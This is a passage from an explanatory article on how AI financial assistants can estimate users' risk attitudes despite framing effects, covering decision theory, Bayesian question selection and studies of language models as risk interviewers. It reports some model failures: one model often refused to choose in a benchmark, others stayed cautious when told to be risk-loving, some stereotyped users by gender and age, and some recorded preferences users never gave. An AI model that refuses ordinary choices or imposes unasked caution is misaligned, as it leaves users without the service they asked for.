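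That restraint is attractive in an agent that handles someone else's money, but the method can be too cautious. Each new frame can only remove rankings, so one careless answer may remove a ranking the user has expressed ten times. Applied strictly, the method doesn't even let us conclude that Tversky and Kahneman's respondents were better off with the extra $10, because most of them gave it up in one of the two frames.

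Bernheim and Rangel therefore let an analyst exclude choices that people made under a misunderstanding. This brings back the need to identify mistakes, though with a narrower test. The assistant has to show that the user got a fact wrong, such as the odds of the bet, and can't just decide that the user's feelings were mistaken.

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of detecting poor choices in experiments with more than 4,000 people. Checking whether people understood the problem was reliable for the choices it flagged, but it missed many that were objectively poor. Asking people how confident they were worked badly, because low confidence often meant that they feared an unlucky result or found the options almost equally good. High confidence also proves little, since people can be sure of something false.

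An assistant shouldn't discard an answer because the user sounded hesitant. It could ask, "How likely do you think this bet is to get you back to $10,000?" If the chance is one in ten and the user says "about even", the user has misunderstood the odds, and the assistant can explain them and ask again. If the user knows the odds and still gives inconsistent answers, this approach gives the assistant no basis for placing the bet itself or for calling a refusal better, so the assistant returns the decision to the user or follows an instruction the user gave earlier.

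### When breaking an axiom may be rational

The discussion so far has assumed that a careful person would want to follow expected utility theory. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two main defences of the theory, that its axioms are requirements of rationality and that people who follow it do better in the long run. The long-run argument is weaker for someone investing for retirement, who will retire only once and so can't average the results over many retirements.

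The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that rational people can also differ in how much weight they give to the worse outcomes of a gamble. In her theory, the value of a gamble with two outcomes is

u(worse outcome) + r(p) × [u(better outcome) − u(worse outcome)],

where p is the chance of the better outcome. Expected utility theory is the special case in which r(p) equals p. If r(p) is p², an even chance of doing better counts for only a quarter. The formula resembles prospect theory's decision weights, but Buchak doesn't regard r as a distorted view of the odds. The person knows that the chance is one half and cares more about how badly things could go.

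This can justify the popular answers to Allais's problem. Suppose that utility is the square root of money, scaled so that $1 million is worth 1 and $5 million is worth 2.24. With r(p) = p², the certain $1 million is worth 1. The gamble has a 99 percent chance of at least $1 million and a 10 percent chance of $5 million, so it is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1.24, or about 0.99, and the person takes the certain million. In the other pair, the person takes the 10 percent chance of $5 million, because it is worth 0.10² × 2.24 = 0.022, while the 11 percent chance of $1 million is worth 0.11² = 0.012.

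Critics reply that someone like this may make a plan and then want to abandon it halfway through, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Buchak's defenders can answer that a person may stick to a plan for the reasons that made it a good one. An assistant doesn't have to settle the dispute. If a user understands the conflict and still keeps the Allais pattern, the assistant can store a weight on bad outcomes alongside ρ instead of using ρ alone.

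Regret is another possible reason for breaking an axiom. Herweg and colleagues used this pair of gambles, in which a single random draw decides what both of them pay:

| Chance of each result | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles have a 20 percent chance of €30, but the first has a 42 percent chance of €9 and the second only 38 percent. Everyone should take the first, according to the dominance axiom. But anyone who does has a 20 percent chance of getting nothing and learning that the second would have paid €30. Someone who takes the second can miss out on at most €21. A person who particularly dreads missing out on a large amount might give up 36 cents of average payoff to avoid it. In an earlier experiment with smaller stakes, 42 percent of people took the second gamble.

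When Herweg and colleagues listed the payoffs without showing which ones went together, nobody violated dominance. That fits the regret explanation, but the list also made it easy to see which gamble was better. For the other axioms, most of the clear violations still counted as intentional in this layout. Regret can't be the main reason for those violations, because people couldn't see what they might miss by choosing one gamble over the other.

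Neither theory does much to justify an answer that changes with the wording alone. Buchak's formula uses only final outcomes and their probabilities, so it gives the same value to both versions of the disease problem. Regret depends on what a person gave up and will later find out, neither of which changes when the assistant rephrases a question. The Cornell students who chose differently after refusing the safe plan had more justification, because they had given something up.

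The assistant can ask how the two situations differ apart from the wording. A user might explain that one bet would settle tonight, while the other would leave them watching the price for a month. The profile should then keep both answers and record the circumstances of each. If the user can't name a difference but still wants to keep both answers, they would need an argument like Bermúdez's, that two descriptions of the same act can bring out different reasons for it.

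## Estimating a risk attitude from inconsistent answers

An assistant can't ask users to reconsider every pair of conflicting answers, but it can combine the answers statistically. It treats each answer as the sum of the user's risk attitude, an effect of the frame and random error, and estimates all three. This assumes that the user already has a risk attitude, which may not be true of people who form their preferences while answering.

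### Separating the attitude from the frame

Let a be the user's risk attitude, in standard deviations from the population average, with positive numbers for more cautious people. Let f be how much more cautious the user sounds when a question talks about gains, and suppose that talk of losses moves the answer just as far the other way. Then

answer to a gain question = a + f + random error,
answer to a loss question = a − f + random error.

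Before hearing any answers, the assistant gives a and f independent standard normal priors. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, and knowing one would not help predict the other.

Suppose the user answers so many gain questions that the random errors cancel out, and the average is 1.2. These answers determine that a + f = 1.2, but not how much of the total is a. Since a and f were equally uncertain, the best estimate of a is half the total, or 0.6. The variance of a falls from 1 to 0.5, and more gain questions can't reduce it further because they all measure the same sum. An assistant whose model left out f would attribute the whole 1.2 to the user's attitude, with almost no remaining variance.

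Loss questions provide the missing information. If their average is −0.4, adding the two equations gives 2a = 0.8 and subtracting them gives 2f = 1.6. So a is 0.4 and f is 0.8, which describes a user who is slightly more cautious than average and strongly affected by wording.

The next table gives the estimate of a, plus or minus one standard deviation, for smaller numbers of questions. It assumes that the random error in each answer has a variance of 1 and that the averages are still 1.2 and −0.4.

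| Number of questions | All gain, f in the model | All gain, no f in the model | Half gain and half loss, f in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.48 ± 0.77 | 0.80 ± 0.58 | 0.27 ± 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.59 ± 0.72 | 1.14 ± 0.22 | 0.38 ± 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.60 ± 0.71 | 1.19 ± 0.10 | 0.40 ± 0.10 |

One question in each frame gives a more precise estimate than 100 gain questions. If the model omits f, the assistant's estimate from 100 gain questions is about eight standard deviations from the user's attitude of 0.4.

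The even split between a and f comes from the priors, which the assistant could check with a sample of users who had answered both gain and loss questions. Let r be the correlation between their gain and loss answers, corrected for random error. In this model, attitudes account for (1 + r)/2 of the variation in gain answers that remains after random error is removed. At r = 0.5 that is three quarters, so a gain average of 1.2 would imply an a of 0.9. At r = 0 it is one half, as in the example. American adults' buying and selling prices for lottery tickets were uncorrelated or weakly negatively correlated, so an even split may not understate the role of attitudes for some frames.

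The assistant should also allow for any effect that gain wording has on the average person. If gain wording makes the average person more cautious by 0.5, the assistant should subtract 0.5 before dividing the rest, which lowers the estimate from gain questions alone to 0.35.

### If the attitude doesn't lie midway

The estimate of 0.4 assumes that the user's attitude lies midway between the answers in the two frames. Suppose instead that loss wording moves the user k times as far as gain wording, so that loss answers average a − kf. The same two averages then fit many different attitudes:

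| k | Attitude a | Effect of gain wording f |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only gain wording has an effect) | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| 1/3 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

If only loss wording has an effect, a is 1.2. All these combinations fit the answers perfectly, so further questions in the same two frames can't show which is right. If k were 3, an assistant that asked 50 gain and 50 loss questions would still report 0.40 ± 0.10, even though the user's attitude was 0.8.

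Framing experiments rarely help determine k, because they measure only the gap between frames. When DeKay described every outcome, people took the gamble in 25.0 percent of choices in the saving frame and 34.9 percent in the dying frame. People unaffected by either wording might have taken it about 30 percent of the time, or 25 percent if only the dying wording has an effect. Adding a third wording wouldn't help, because it could shift answers by another unknown amount.

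Reconsidered answers could provide outside evidence about k. If users with averages of 1.2 and −0.4 typically settled on 0.6 after seeing the conflict, k would be about 1.7. But this works only if users' reconsidered answers are closer to their attitudes than their original answers were.

### Choosing each question from earlier answers

Few users will answer 100 questions, so an assistant has to choose its questions well. *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2018) describes a method called dynamically optimized sequential experimentation (DOSE). It starts with a prior over a person's risk aversion, loss aversion λ and consistency. A computer calculates how much information each possible question is expected to provide, asks the most informative one, updates the prior based on the answer, and repeats.

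To allow for mistakes, DOSE treats every choice as a matter of probability:

chance of taking the gamble = 1 / (1 + e^(−μV)),

where V is the value of the gamble minus the value of the sure amount, and μ is higher for more consistent people.

Imagine that a user's λ is equally likely to be 0.5, 1 or 2, that μ is 0.5, and that the value function has no curvature. The assistant can offer an even chance of winning $10 or losing either $2 or $12, with $0 as the alternative:

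| λ | Chance of accepting the $2 version | Chance of accepting the $12 version | Probability of this λ after the user accepts the $12 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 73% | 64% |
| 1 | 88% | 38% | 33% |
| 2 | 82% | 3% | 3% |

Nearly everyone would accept the $2 version, so the answer would provide only about 0.01 bits of information on average, where one bit is the information in a fair coin flip. The $12 version would provide about 0.30 bits, so DOSE would select it. If the user accepts by mistake, a λ of 2 still has a 3 percent probability, which later answers can raise. A method that ruled out half of the possible values after each answer could not correct this mistake.

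Chapman and colleagues tested this on data from 120 students who had each answered 140 questions. They let DOSE choose the order of the questions and compared its early estimates with the estimates from all 140. After 20 questions, DOSE's estimates were off by about 12 percent, while estimates from questions in random order were off by 21 to 22 percent. Random ordering took about 50 questions to become as accurate as DOSE was after 20.

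They also simulated 10,000 people whose true attitudes they knew:

| Method | Average error in loss aversion | Average error in risk aversion | Rank correlation with true risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOSE, 20 questions | 15% | 15% | 0.79 |
| DOSE, 10 questions | 21% | 21% | 0.66 |
| Price lists | 36% | 37% | 0.45 |
| Menu of gambles | not measured | 35% | 0.28 |

The simulated people made random mistakes but were not affected by framing, so these results measure only how accurate DOSE is when answers contain random error. The gain in accuracy was similar when DOSE chose its questions using the wrong utility function, but using the wrong function is a different problem from a frame that shifts the answers.

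DOSE also did well with real people. *Looming Large or Seeming Small* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that DOSE estimates of risk aversion made about six months apart correlated at 0.41, compared with 0.26 to 0.33 for two price lists and an investment question. By the DOSE estimates, 57 percent of a representative sample of 1,000 Americans had a λ below 1, meaning that they gave losses less weight than gains, which a fixed questionnaire could easily have missed. When offered an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12, 60 percent accepted, although economists had predicted about 30 percent.

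DOSE's prior had an average λ of 2.3, but its questions could still lead to bets that lose money on average. An earlier study had offered people 56 gambles, none of which lost money on average, so it had little chance of finding people who would accept one that did. An assistant that chose its questions on the assumption that everyone is loss averse would have the same problem.

### When every question shares a frame

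An adaptive method can also converge quickly on an estimate that is an artefact of framing. Suppose a user follows prospect theory with the 1992 parameters and never makes a careless mistake. An assistant asks questions to find the user's price for an equal chance of $1,000 or $2,000, describing every option as a gain on top of $1,000. With ten questions that each halve the remaining range, it would estimate the price at $1,374, to within a dollar. If it described the same options as losses from $2,000, it would estimate $1,592 after ten questions.

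According to *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025), adaptive methods rely on their model both to choose the questions and to interpret the answers. An assistant whose model leaves out f has no reason to try loss wording, because its model predicts the same answer in either frame. It then treats consistent answers to gain-worded questions as evidence about the user's risk attitude.

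*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) links errors in the model to this sort of bias, and finds that models that allow for more random error are less affected. In the earlier example, allowing for more random error would only make the estimate go wrong more slowly. If the assistant without f assumed an error variance of 4 instead of 1, its estimate after 100 gain questions would be 1.15 ± 0.20, still far from 0.4.

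Adding f to the model changes which question is most useful. After 20 gain questions, the variance of a is 0.51. Another gain question would leave it at 0.51, but a loss question would reduce it to 0.18, so an assistant choosing the most informative question would switch to the loss frame. If it chose this way from the start, it would switch after one gain question.

In this example, f is a nuisance parameter, which is a quantity that affects the answers but isn't what the researcher wants to know. *Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* (2023) analyses the general version of this problem and concludes that the learner has to learn about nuisance parameters too, or they can interfere with its other inferences. An assistant should therefore use some of its questions to find out how wording affects the user.

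The reference point can cause the same trouble. DOSE assumed that everyone counts gains and losses from $0. When Chapman and colleagues reanalysed the answers to the 20 questions under other assumptions, the share of people with a λ below 1 changed considerably:

| Assumed reference point | Share with λ below 1 |
|---|---|
| $0 | 57% |
| The sure amount in each question | 47% |
| The gamble's expected value | 73% |
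| The gamble itself | 49% |
| Whichever option the person chooses | 46% |

A reference point of $0 explained the choices best overall, correctly predicting 74 percent of them. But for 47 percent of participants, at least one other reference point predicted more of their choices. An assistant that assumes the wrong reference point could therefore misclassify a user even after asking 20 carefully chosen questions.

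### What behaviour alone can't show

The difficulty of separating a from f is one case of a wider problem in inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that infers what people want from what they do. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the approach with a similar method in economics. Both look for a reward function that would explain a person's choices by assigning a value to each action in each situation. In one large application, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the results improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

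Both methods usually assume that people choose rationally apart from random shocks. Even then, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a family of them. For example, adding a bonus for entering a situation and subtracting an equivalent amount for leaving it changes the rewards but not the best choice. Researchers therefore add conventions that pick out one reward function.

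The problem becomes much worse if people can be irrational in unknown ways. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planner, the process that turns the person's wants into actions. They prove that any reward function can explain any behaviour if the planner is free to vary, because a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour fits every reward function.

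Suppose an assistant sees the user whose account has fallen to $9,000 take the $200 long shot. The user may like risk and have chosen well, or may dislike risk but have given in to a wish to get back to $10,000. The user could even want to lose money and always do the opposite of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching the user for longer wouldn't rule out any of these explanations.

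Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, doesn't solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By that measure, some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be, such as that the person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit, or that the person wants exactly whatever they do. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also leaves behaviour unchanged and adds very little to the program. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish someone who wants money and pursues it sensibly from someone who wants to be poor but systematically acts against that goal.

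They argue that a sensible account of a person is longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify each bias in detail, including why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This argument is informal, and the result also depends on using a reasonable programming language. The proof that behaviour fits any reward function doesn't depend on either.

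People can still guess what others want, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. An assistant that assumed users generally prefer more money and usually choose sensibly could dismiss the absurd explanations straight away.

Such modest assumptions do less to settle the conflict between gain and loss answers. The answers could believably come from a cautious person tempted by the chance to recover a loss or from a bold person made timid by talk of gains. In the model with a and f, choosing a value for k is a normative assumption too, and the assistant can't justify it by collecting more of the same answers.

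An assistant can better estimate a person's risk attitude if it knows what they are trying to achieve in at least some cases. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an attempt to learn the planner from data. It starts with a planner that is rational apart from random error, then adjusts it to fit the behaviour of someone who makes systematic mistakes. An assistant could similarly use Oprea's mirrors, which carry no risk, to measure a user's pricing errors without first knowing their risk attitude.

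Applying that measurement to gambles requires the further assumption that people make the same errors when they face risk. Asking users which of their answers was a mistake provides more evidence, but Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's judgments of their own rationality also change with the order of the questions and the arguments they have just heard.

### Learning from real choices

An assistant could learn from what the user buys and sells instead of asking questions. Some methods for doing this allow for prospect theory. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) models people as learners who weigh gains and losses differently, and adjusts the parameters until the model reproduces their observed choices. This describes behaviour more realistically than assuming that everyone maximizes expected utility.

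Reproducing someone's behaviour isn't always a good way to serve them. In *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation*, Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues (2021) trained agents to optimize a measure based on cumulative prospect theory. In the same environment, these agents behaved more like a human user than an agent maximizing expected utility did. An investing assistant trained this way might learn to chase losses because its user does. To decide whether it should, it would still need to know whether the user regards chasing losses as a mistake.

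Real choices also have reference points, which an assistant may not be able to observe. A user deciding whether to sell a fund may compare its price with what they paid, last month's peak or the percentage the app shows in red. The assistant can see that they sold, but not which comparison they made. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small*, participants received $15 before the 20 questions to cover possible losses. Suppose someone then accepted an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. If they counted from $0 and had no curvature in their value function, their λ must be below about 0.83. If they counted the $15 as a gain, the choice was between a sure $15 and an even chance of $25 or $3. Every outcome was then a gain, so the choice implies nothing about λ, but it does imply that their ρ was below about −0.2.

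The assistant can learn more by watching the same user in different circumstances. If the user repeatedly took bets like the $200 long shot only after their balance fell, the assistant would have good evidence that the earlier balance affected their choices. Such a clean comparison is rarely possible with real accounts, because a market fall may also change the user's plans, income or view of the economy.

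Liu, Wu and Liu (2019), in *Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied people deciding how many times to pump up a virtual balloon that could burst. They found that risk-prone people's choices depended mostly on the current number of pumps, while risk-averse people relied more on whether the balloon had burst in the previous round and on how earlier rounds had ended. An assistant that looked only at the current round would miss part of what drove the risk-averse people's choices.

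Some records contain no information about users' attitudes to risk. Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz (2023), in *Evaluating the Risk Alignment of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, warn that this can happen when an AI system learns from people's preferences between examples of behaviour, because of how the comparisons are set up. For instance, an assistant might show users two finished investment histories, one ending at $11,000 and the other at $9,000, and ask which they prefer. Almost everyone, cautious or bold, would choose the larger amount. To learn about their attitudes to risk, the assistant would have to ask them to choose between the investments before the results were known, and its description of the investments could again affect the answer.

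## Language models as interviewers and interpreters of risk attitudes

An assistant built on a language model usually has to work from sentences such as "I'd hate to lose this, but I don't want to miss out either," rather than the clean choices that statistical methods need. The model has to word a question, interpret the reply, infer a risk level, store it in the user's profile and later act on it. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which stored preferences affect an agent's actions and the outcomes then update those preferences. An early misreading can therefore influence many later decisions.

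### Interviewing people about their investments

A questionnaire gives every user the same wording, but a language model usually composes its questions as it goes. It might ask one user what worries them, which brings reasons for caution to mind first, and ask another what they hope for. If the assistant saves only the risk tolerance it inferred, nobody can tell afterwards how much the wording of the question affected it.

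In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues tested free-text interviews against a known answer. They recruited 64 people at a university and had each of them impersonate investors from short written stories. Each investor had three preferences, such as a liking for regular dividends, which the participant had to work out from the story. An adviser running on Llama-3.1 8B, a small model, asked questions until it judged that it had covered everything, and the model then summarised the replies as a profile. A human financial expert also interviewed three participants for each investor. The table shows how many of the preferences each adviser recorded correctly, where guessing would score 50 percent:

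| Investor | Human expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Growth-oriented, likes healthcare | 78% | 78% |
| Conservative, wants steady income | 89% | 82% |
| Risk-taking, buys undervalued companies | 89% | 53% |

The model did about as well as the expert with two of the investors but little better than chance with the risk-taking one. The expert's 89 percent is only 8 out of 9 preferences, so the comparison is rough. Some errors occurred because participants confused growth stocks with value stocks. In other cases the model recorded a preference that the participant hadn't expressed, especially when the participant was unsure or gave contradictory answers. One participant asked for companies that sell non-essential consumer goods but also for stocks that don't follow the economic cycle, although sales of such goods do follow it. An assistant that asks users about risk will often have to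 interpret contradictions like this.

The participants then discussed four shares with the adviser and ranked them. With no profile, their rankings correlated at 0.11 with the ranking an expert had prepared for that investor. With a profile that captured more than half of the preferences, the correlation rose to 0.48, and with a worse profile it was −0.23. The bad profiles may not have caused all of the drop, since a participant who misunderstood the story could have both misled the interviewer and ranked the shares badly.

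Participants felt about equally well understood with and without a personal profile. They were also more willing to use an adviser with an extroverted manner than one with a conscientious manner, although their rankings were somewhat worse with the extroverted one. A company that judged its assistant by user satisfaction could therefore easily miss a failed interview.

Most of the preferences in this experiment concerned types of company, so the scores don't measure how well a model can estimate what a user would pay to avoid a spread of outcomes. The participants were also playing roles with fixed preferences, which real users may not have.

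### Guessing from who the user is

A model can also infer a person's risk level without asking questions. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) tested whether two small models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, could match the risk level of a user profile. They used profiles of 400 fictional people, half men and half women, written by another model. One was Hassan, a 28-year-old software engineer in Dubai who hikes in the desert and follows the stock market.

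The models first had to classify each person as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. Llama classified 94.5 percent of the women as risk-averse but only 24.5 percent of the men, and OLMo's figures were 90 and 16 percent. Both models also classified older people as more cautious. When the models had to divide $10 between shares and government bonds as each person would, Llama put an average of $6.33 into shares for men and $5.11 for women.

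Liu and colleagues consider these results reasonable because studies of real people also find more caution, on average, among women and older people. But the average difference can be small. On Crosetto and Filippin's price lists, men and women differed by at most 0.58 safe choices out of ten, so a rule that labels nearly every woman risk-averse would misjudge many of them. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* warns, based on similar evidence, that models given a persona may behave stereotypically and have particular trouble with uncommon preferences.

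In a third test, the models priced gambles on each person's behalf, and the researchers fitted prospect theory's parameters to the prices. This time gender and age made no significant difference. Loss aversion was about 0.5 for Llama and 1.03 for OLMo whoever they were acting for, so the parameters apparently described the models more than the people.

Liu and colleagues then trained the models to match their behaviour to the profiles. First, they took the label from the classification test as each person's risk attitude. They paired a statement that fitted the label, such as "It feels thrilling to place risky bets or gambles", with one that didn't. Finally, they used direct preference optimization, a common training method, to make the fitting statement more likely. It minimizes

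loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]),

where y⁺ is the fitting statement and y⁻ the other one. The trained model gives a statement the probability π, and the original model gives it π₀. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the fitting statement relative to the other one.

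The researchers report that training brought the models' choices closer to the profiles, especially in complex tasks. The weakness is that the labels in the first step came from a model's own guesses, so success means that the model follows its first guess more consistently. If it wrongly guessed that a bold woman was cautious, training would make it treat her as cautious in more situations.

A better check is to compare models' predictions with real people's choices. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, gave GPT-4o and o1-mini, two OpenAI models, the demographic details of survey participants in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing, and asked them to predict each person's choices between lotteries. Both models predicted more cautious choices than people had made, though o1-mini came closer. Predictions for Nanjing and Hong Kong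 were less accurate with Chinese prompts than with English ones. The language of a conversation could therefore change the risk profile an assistant infers, even when the user's attitude is the same.

### How far one answer moves the advice

Models tend to rely heavily on users' answers about risk. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that models' investment advice depended mainly on the client's self-reported risk tolerance and hardly at all on age, income or when the client would need the money, although these determine how large a loss the client could bear.

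Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, measured how this reliance affects advice when people answer inconsistently. They used an American survey that asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take, with four possible answers from "substantial" to none. The second time, 41 percent gave a different answer. The researchers then described 800 of the households to seven recent models and asked what share of each household's financial assets should be in stocks. They did this twice for each household, changing only the answer about risk.

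When a household's answer had changed, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Averaged over all households, including those with unchanged answers, the movement was 10 to 16 points. This average was about twice as large for people under 40 as for people over 60, partly because younger people changed their answers more often. The models also limited the share of stocks they recommended to older clients, so newer models take some account of age.

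Some of the changed answers may reflect a real change of attitude after the 2008 financial crisis. But the advice changed about as much in a second sample, where people answered twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between.

An assistant could respond less strongly by treating the answer as partly random error. The correction resembles the one for a rating of 8, except that facts such as age and wealth already predict some of the answer:

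weight on the answer = (reliability − share the facts predict) / (1 − share the facts predict).

With a reliability of 0.47 and a predicted share of 0.21, the weight is 0.26 / 0.79, or about 0.33, so a one-level change in the answer should move the estimated attitude by about a third of a level. To see how much the models already discounted the answer, Bakshi and colleagues also told them that people almost always give the same answer when asked again. Five of the seven models responded to the answer no more strongly than before, as if they had already been treating it as nearly error-free. The two Claude models had been discounting it a little. This interpretation assumes that the models accepted the statement as true.

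Warning the models that the answer was unreliable had a bad side effect. They moved everyone towards a middling portfolio, and clients who had said they would take no risk at all got an average of 22 percent in stocks instead of 4 percent. Asking the client worked better. In a further test, the model saw a previous answer and a new one that was one level away. A scripted client either had picked the wrong statement by mistake or had really changed their mind:

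| What the model did | Movement in advice after a mistaken answer | Response to a real change, compared with advising at once |
|---|---|---|
| Advised at once | 33.5 points | 100% |
| Advised after a warning about unreliable answers | 17.8 points | 52% |
| Asked one question and read the reply | 1.9 points | 112% |

The scripted clients knew whether they had made a mistake and said so clearly. A real user who has lost $1,000 might sincerely confirm a new appetite for risk while still measuring gains and losses from the old balance. One follow-up question can catch a mistake, but it won't reveal that the user's answer depends on framing if it keeps the same reference point.

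### A steady model can still misread its user

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, by Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues at the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2026), measured the risk attitudes that models show when a profile gives no guidance. In the basic task, a model chose between a 50 percent chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. A risk-neutral model switches to the sure amount at 10 tokens. Because the sure amounts rose in whole tokens, this gives a certainty equivalent of about 9.5.

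Newer models were closer to risk neutral. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57, GPT-5.1 had 9.29 and GPT-5.6 had 9.49. The newer models' answers also varied less when the researchers changed the wording, the order of the options or the format of the answer. This is probably because they calculate the expected value, which doesn't depend on wording. Older models came closer to risk neutral when they could see all the sure amounts together or reason in writing before they answered, and both conditions make the calculation easier.

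Claude Opus 5 was less consistent than the other three models. When the researchers repeated the same prompt, its certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens, compared with less than 0.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Showing the sure amounts together instead of separately changed Opus 5's certainty equivalent by up to 1.46 tokens but did not affect the other three. The article's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but its table lists spreads, so the higher figures make it the least stable. Opus 5 was also more cautious than the others, and its successor, Opus 5.5, often refused to choose. Some of the other models also had newer versions available, including GPT-6.1 Sol, which Bakshi and colleagues tested.

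Models with a steady risk attitude in one task didn't always show the same attitude in another. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk neutral for a gamble worth $10 on average, but at $10 million it would give up about 8 percent of the average payoff to avoid the risk. Claude Sonnet 5 would give up 24 percent.

None of this shows whether a model judges its user's risk attitude correctly, since a model can be consistently wrong. To be accurate, its estimate must change when the user's attitude changes and stay the same when only the wording does. Gemini 3.8 Flash barely varied in the token task, and its investment advice moved by only 0.6 points when Bakshi and colleagues repeated a prompt. Yet its advice moved by 35 points when a household's answer changed, more than any other model's, so it consistently passed on any error in that answer.

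The benchmark also had models choose for a human they knew nothing about. GPT-5.6 Sol's certainty equivalent was 9.50 both for itself and for the human, while Opus 5's fell from 9.10 for itself to 7.98 for the human, and Kimi K3's from 9.60 to 7.76. An assistant that knows nothing about its user would therefore behave differently depending on which model it runs on.

Suppose a profile covers investments but not travel, and the assistant is renting a car. The rental company offers a $45 waiver that would cover a $2,000 repair bill, which has a 2 percent chance of occurring. The expected bill is $40, so a risk-neutral assistant declines the waiver. A user with ρ = 2 who counts only the $9,000 account as wealth would pay up to about $51 for it. The assistant's choice looks sensible, and the user may never notice that it came from the model's default.

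Other models default to caution. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, tested 50 models and found that training some of them to be more harmless, helpful and honest made them more cautious. A 10 percent rise in a model's ethics score lowered its appetite for risk by 2 to 8 percent. The caution persisted even when the researchers told the models to be risk-loving, so an accurate profile of a bold user might not be enough to make an assistant act boldly. The trained models included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which are several generations old. The more recent benchmark suggests this caution isn't inevitable.

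### When "risk averse" reaches the wrong task

A label such as "risk averse" can also change decisions in which risk attitudes shouldn't matter. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested this in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, however cautious you are. If a lamp is worth $40 to you and the highest rival bid is $37, a bid of $40 wins it for $37. Bidding $35 out of caution loses the lamp without reducing your risk of overpaying, because a bid of $40 can never make you pay more than $40.

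Four models bid an average of $2.67 below the item's value when they had no risk label. The researchers then told them to be risk averse, giving the example of a person who would pay only $4 for a coin toss worth $0 or $10, which implies mild risk aversion (ρ of about 0.24). The average bid fell to $4.71 below the item's value, and the share of written plans that mentioned risk rose from 29 to 99 percent.

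The same label harmed performance more in a school-matching task, where students do best by ranking schools in their true order of preference. It raised the share of school pairs that the models ranked in the wrong order from 4.2 to about 18.8 percent. Telling the models to be risk neutral or risk seeking also increased errors, but by less.

The researchers chose older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, because they still made enough mistakes to study. The effect on bids wasn't significant in a stricter check that treated the four models as the sample. The label also described the agent itself, and a model might respond differently to "your user is risk averse". Still, an assistant that put a label for the user's attitude to investment risk into every prompt would risk bidding too low on furniture for the user.

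A label such as "cautious" also doesn't specify how much caution to apply, so that depends on the model. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave agents short descriptions of their attitude to risk and had them look for food at one of nine locations. Locations further out had more food but a greater danger from predators. Agents described as cautious chose location 3.1 on average, and predators caught them on 15 percent of trials. Agents described as risk-taking chose location 7.2 on average, and predators caught them on 58 percent. When two agents had to share a result, each moved towards the other's choices, and the more cautious agent moved further. If the same happens when assistants plan together, a cautious user's assistant could take more risk than the user wants because a friend's assistant is bolder. The study tested only one model, Llama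 3.3 70B.

Developers can also adjust a model's risk attitude by changing its internal activity. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, had Gemma 2 9B choose repeatedly between gambles paying $0, $50 or $100. They identified patterns in its internal activity that correlated with its preferences, then added or subtracted such a pattern as the model ran. This made its choices bolder or more cautious, and also changed how risky it judged acts such as forging a signature to be. A developer who used this method to make a model bolder about investments would have to check whether it also treated other dangers as less serious.

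### The latest mood and the forgotten frame

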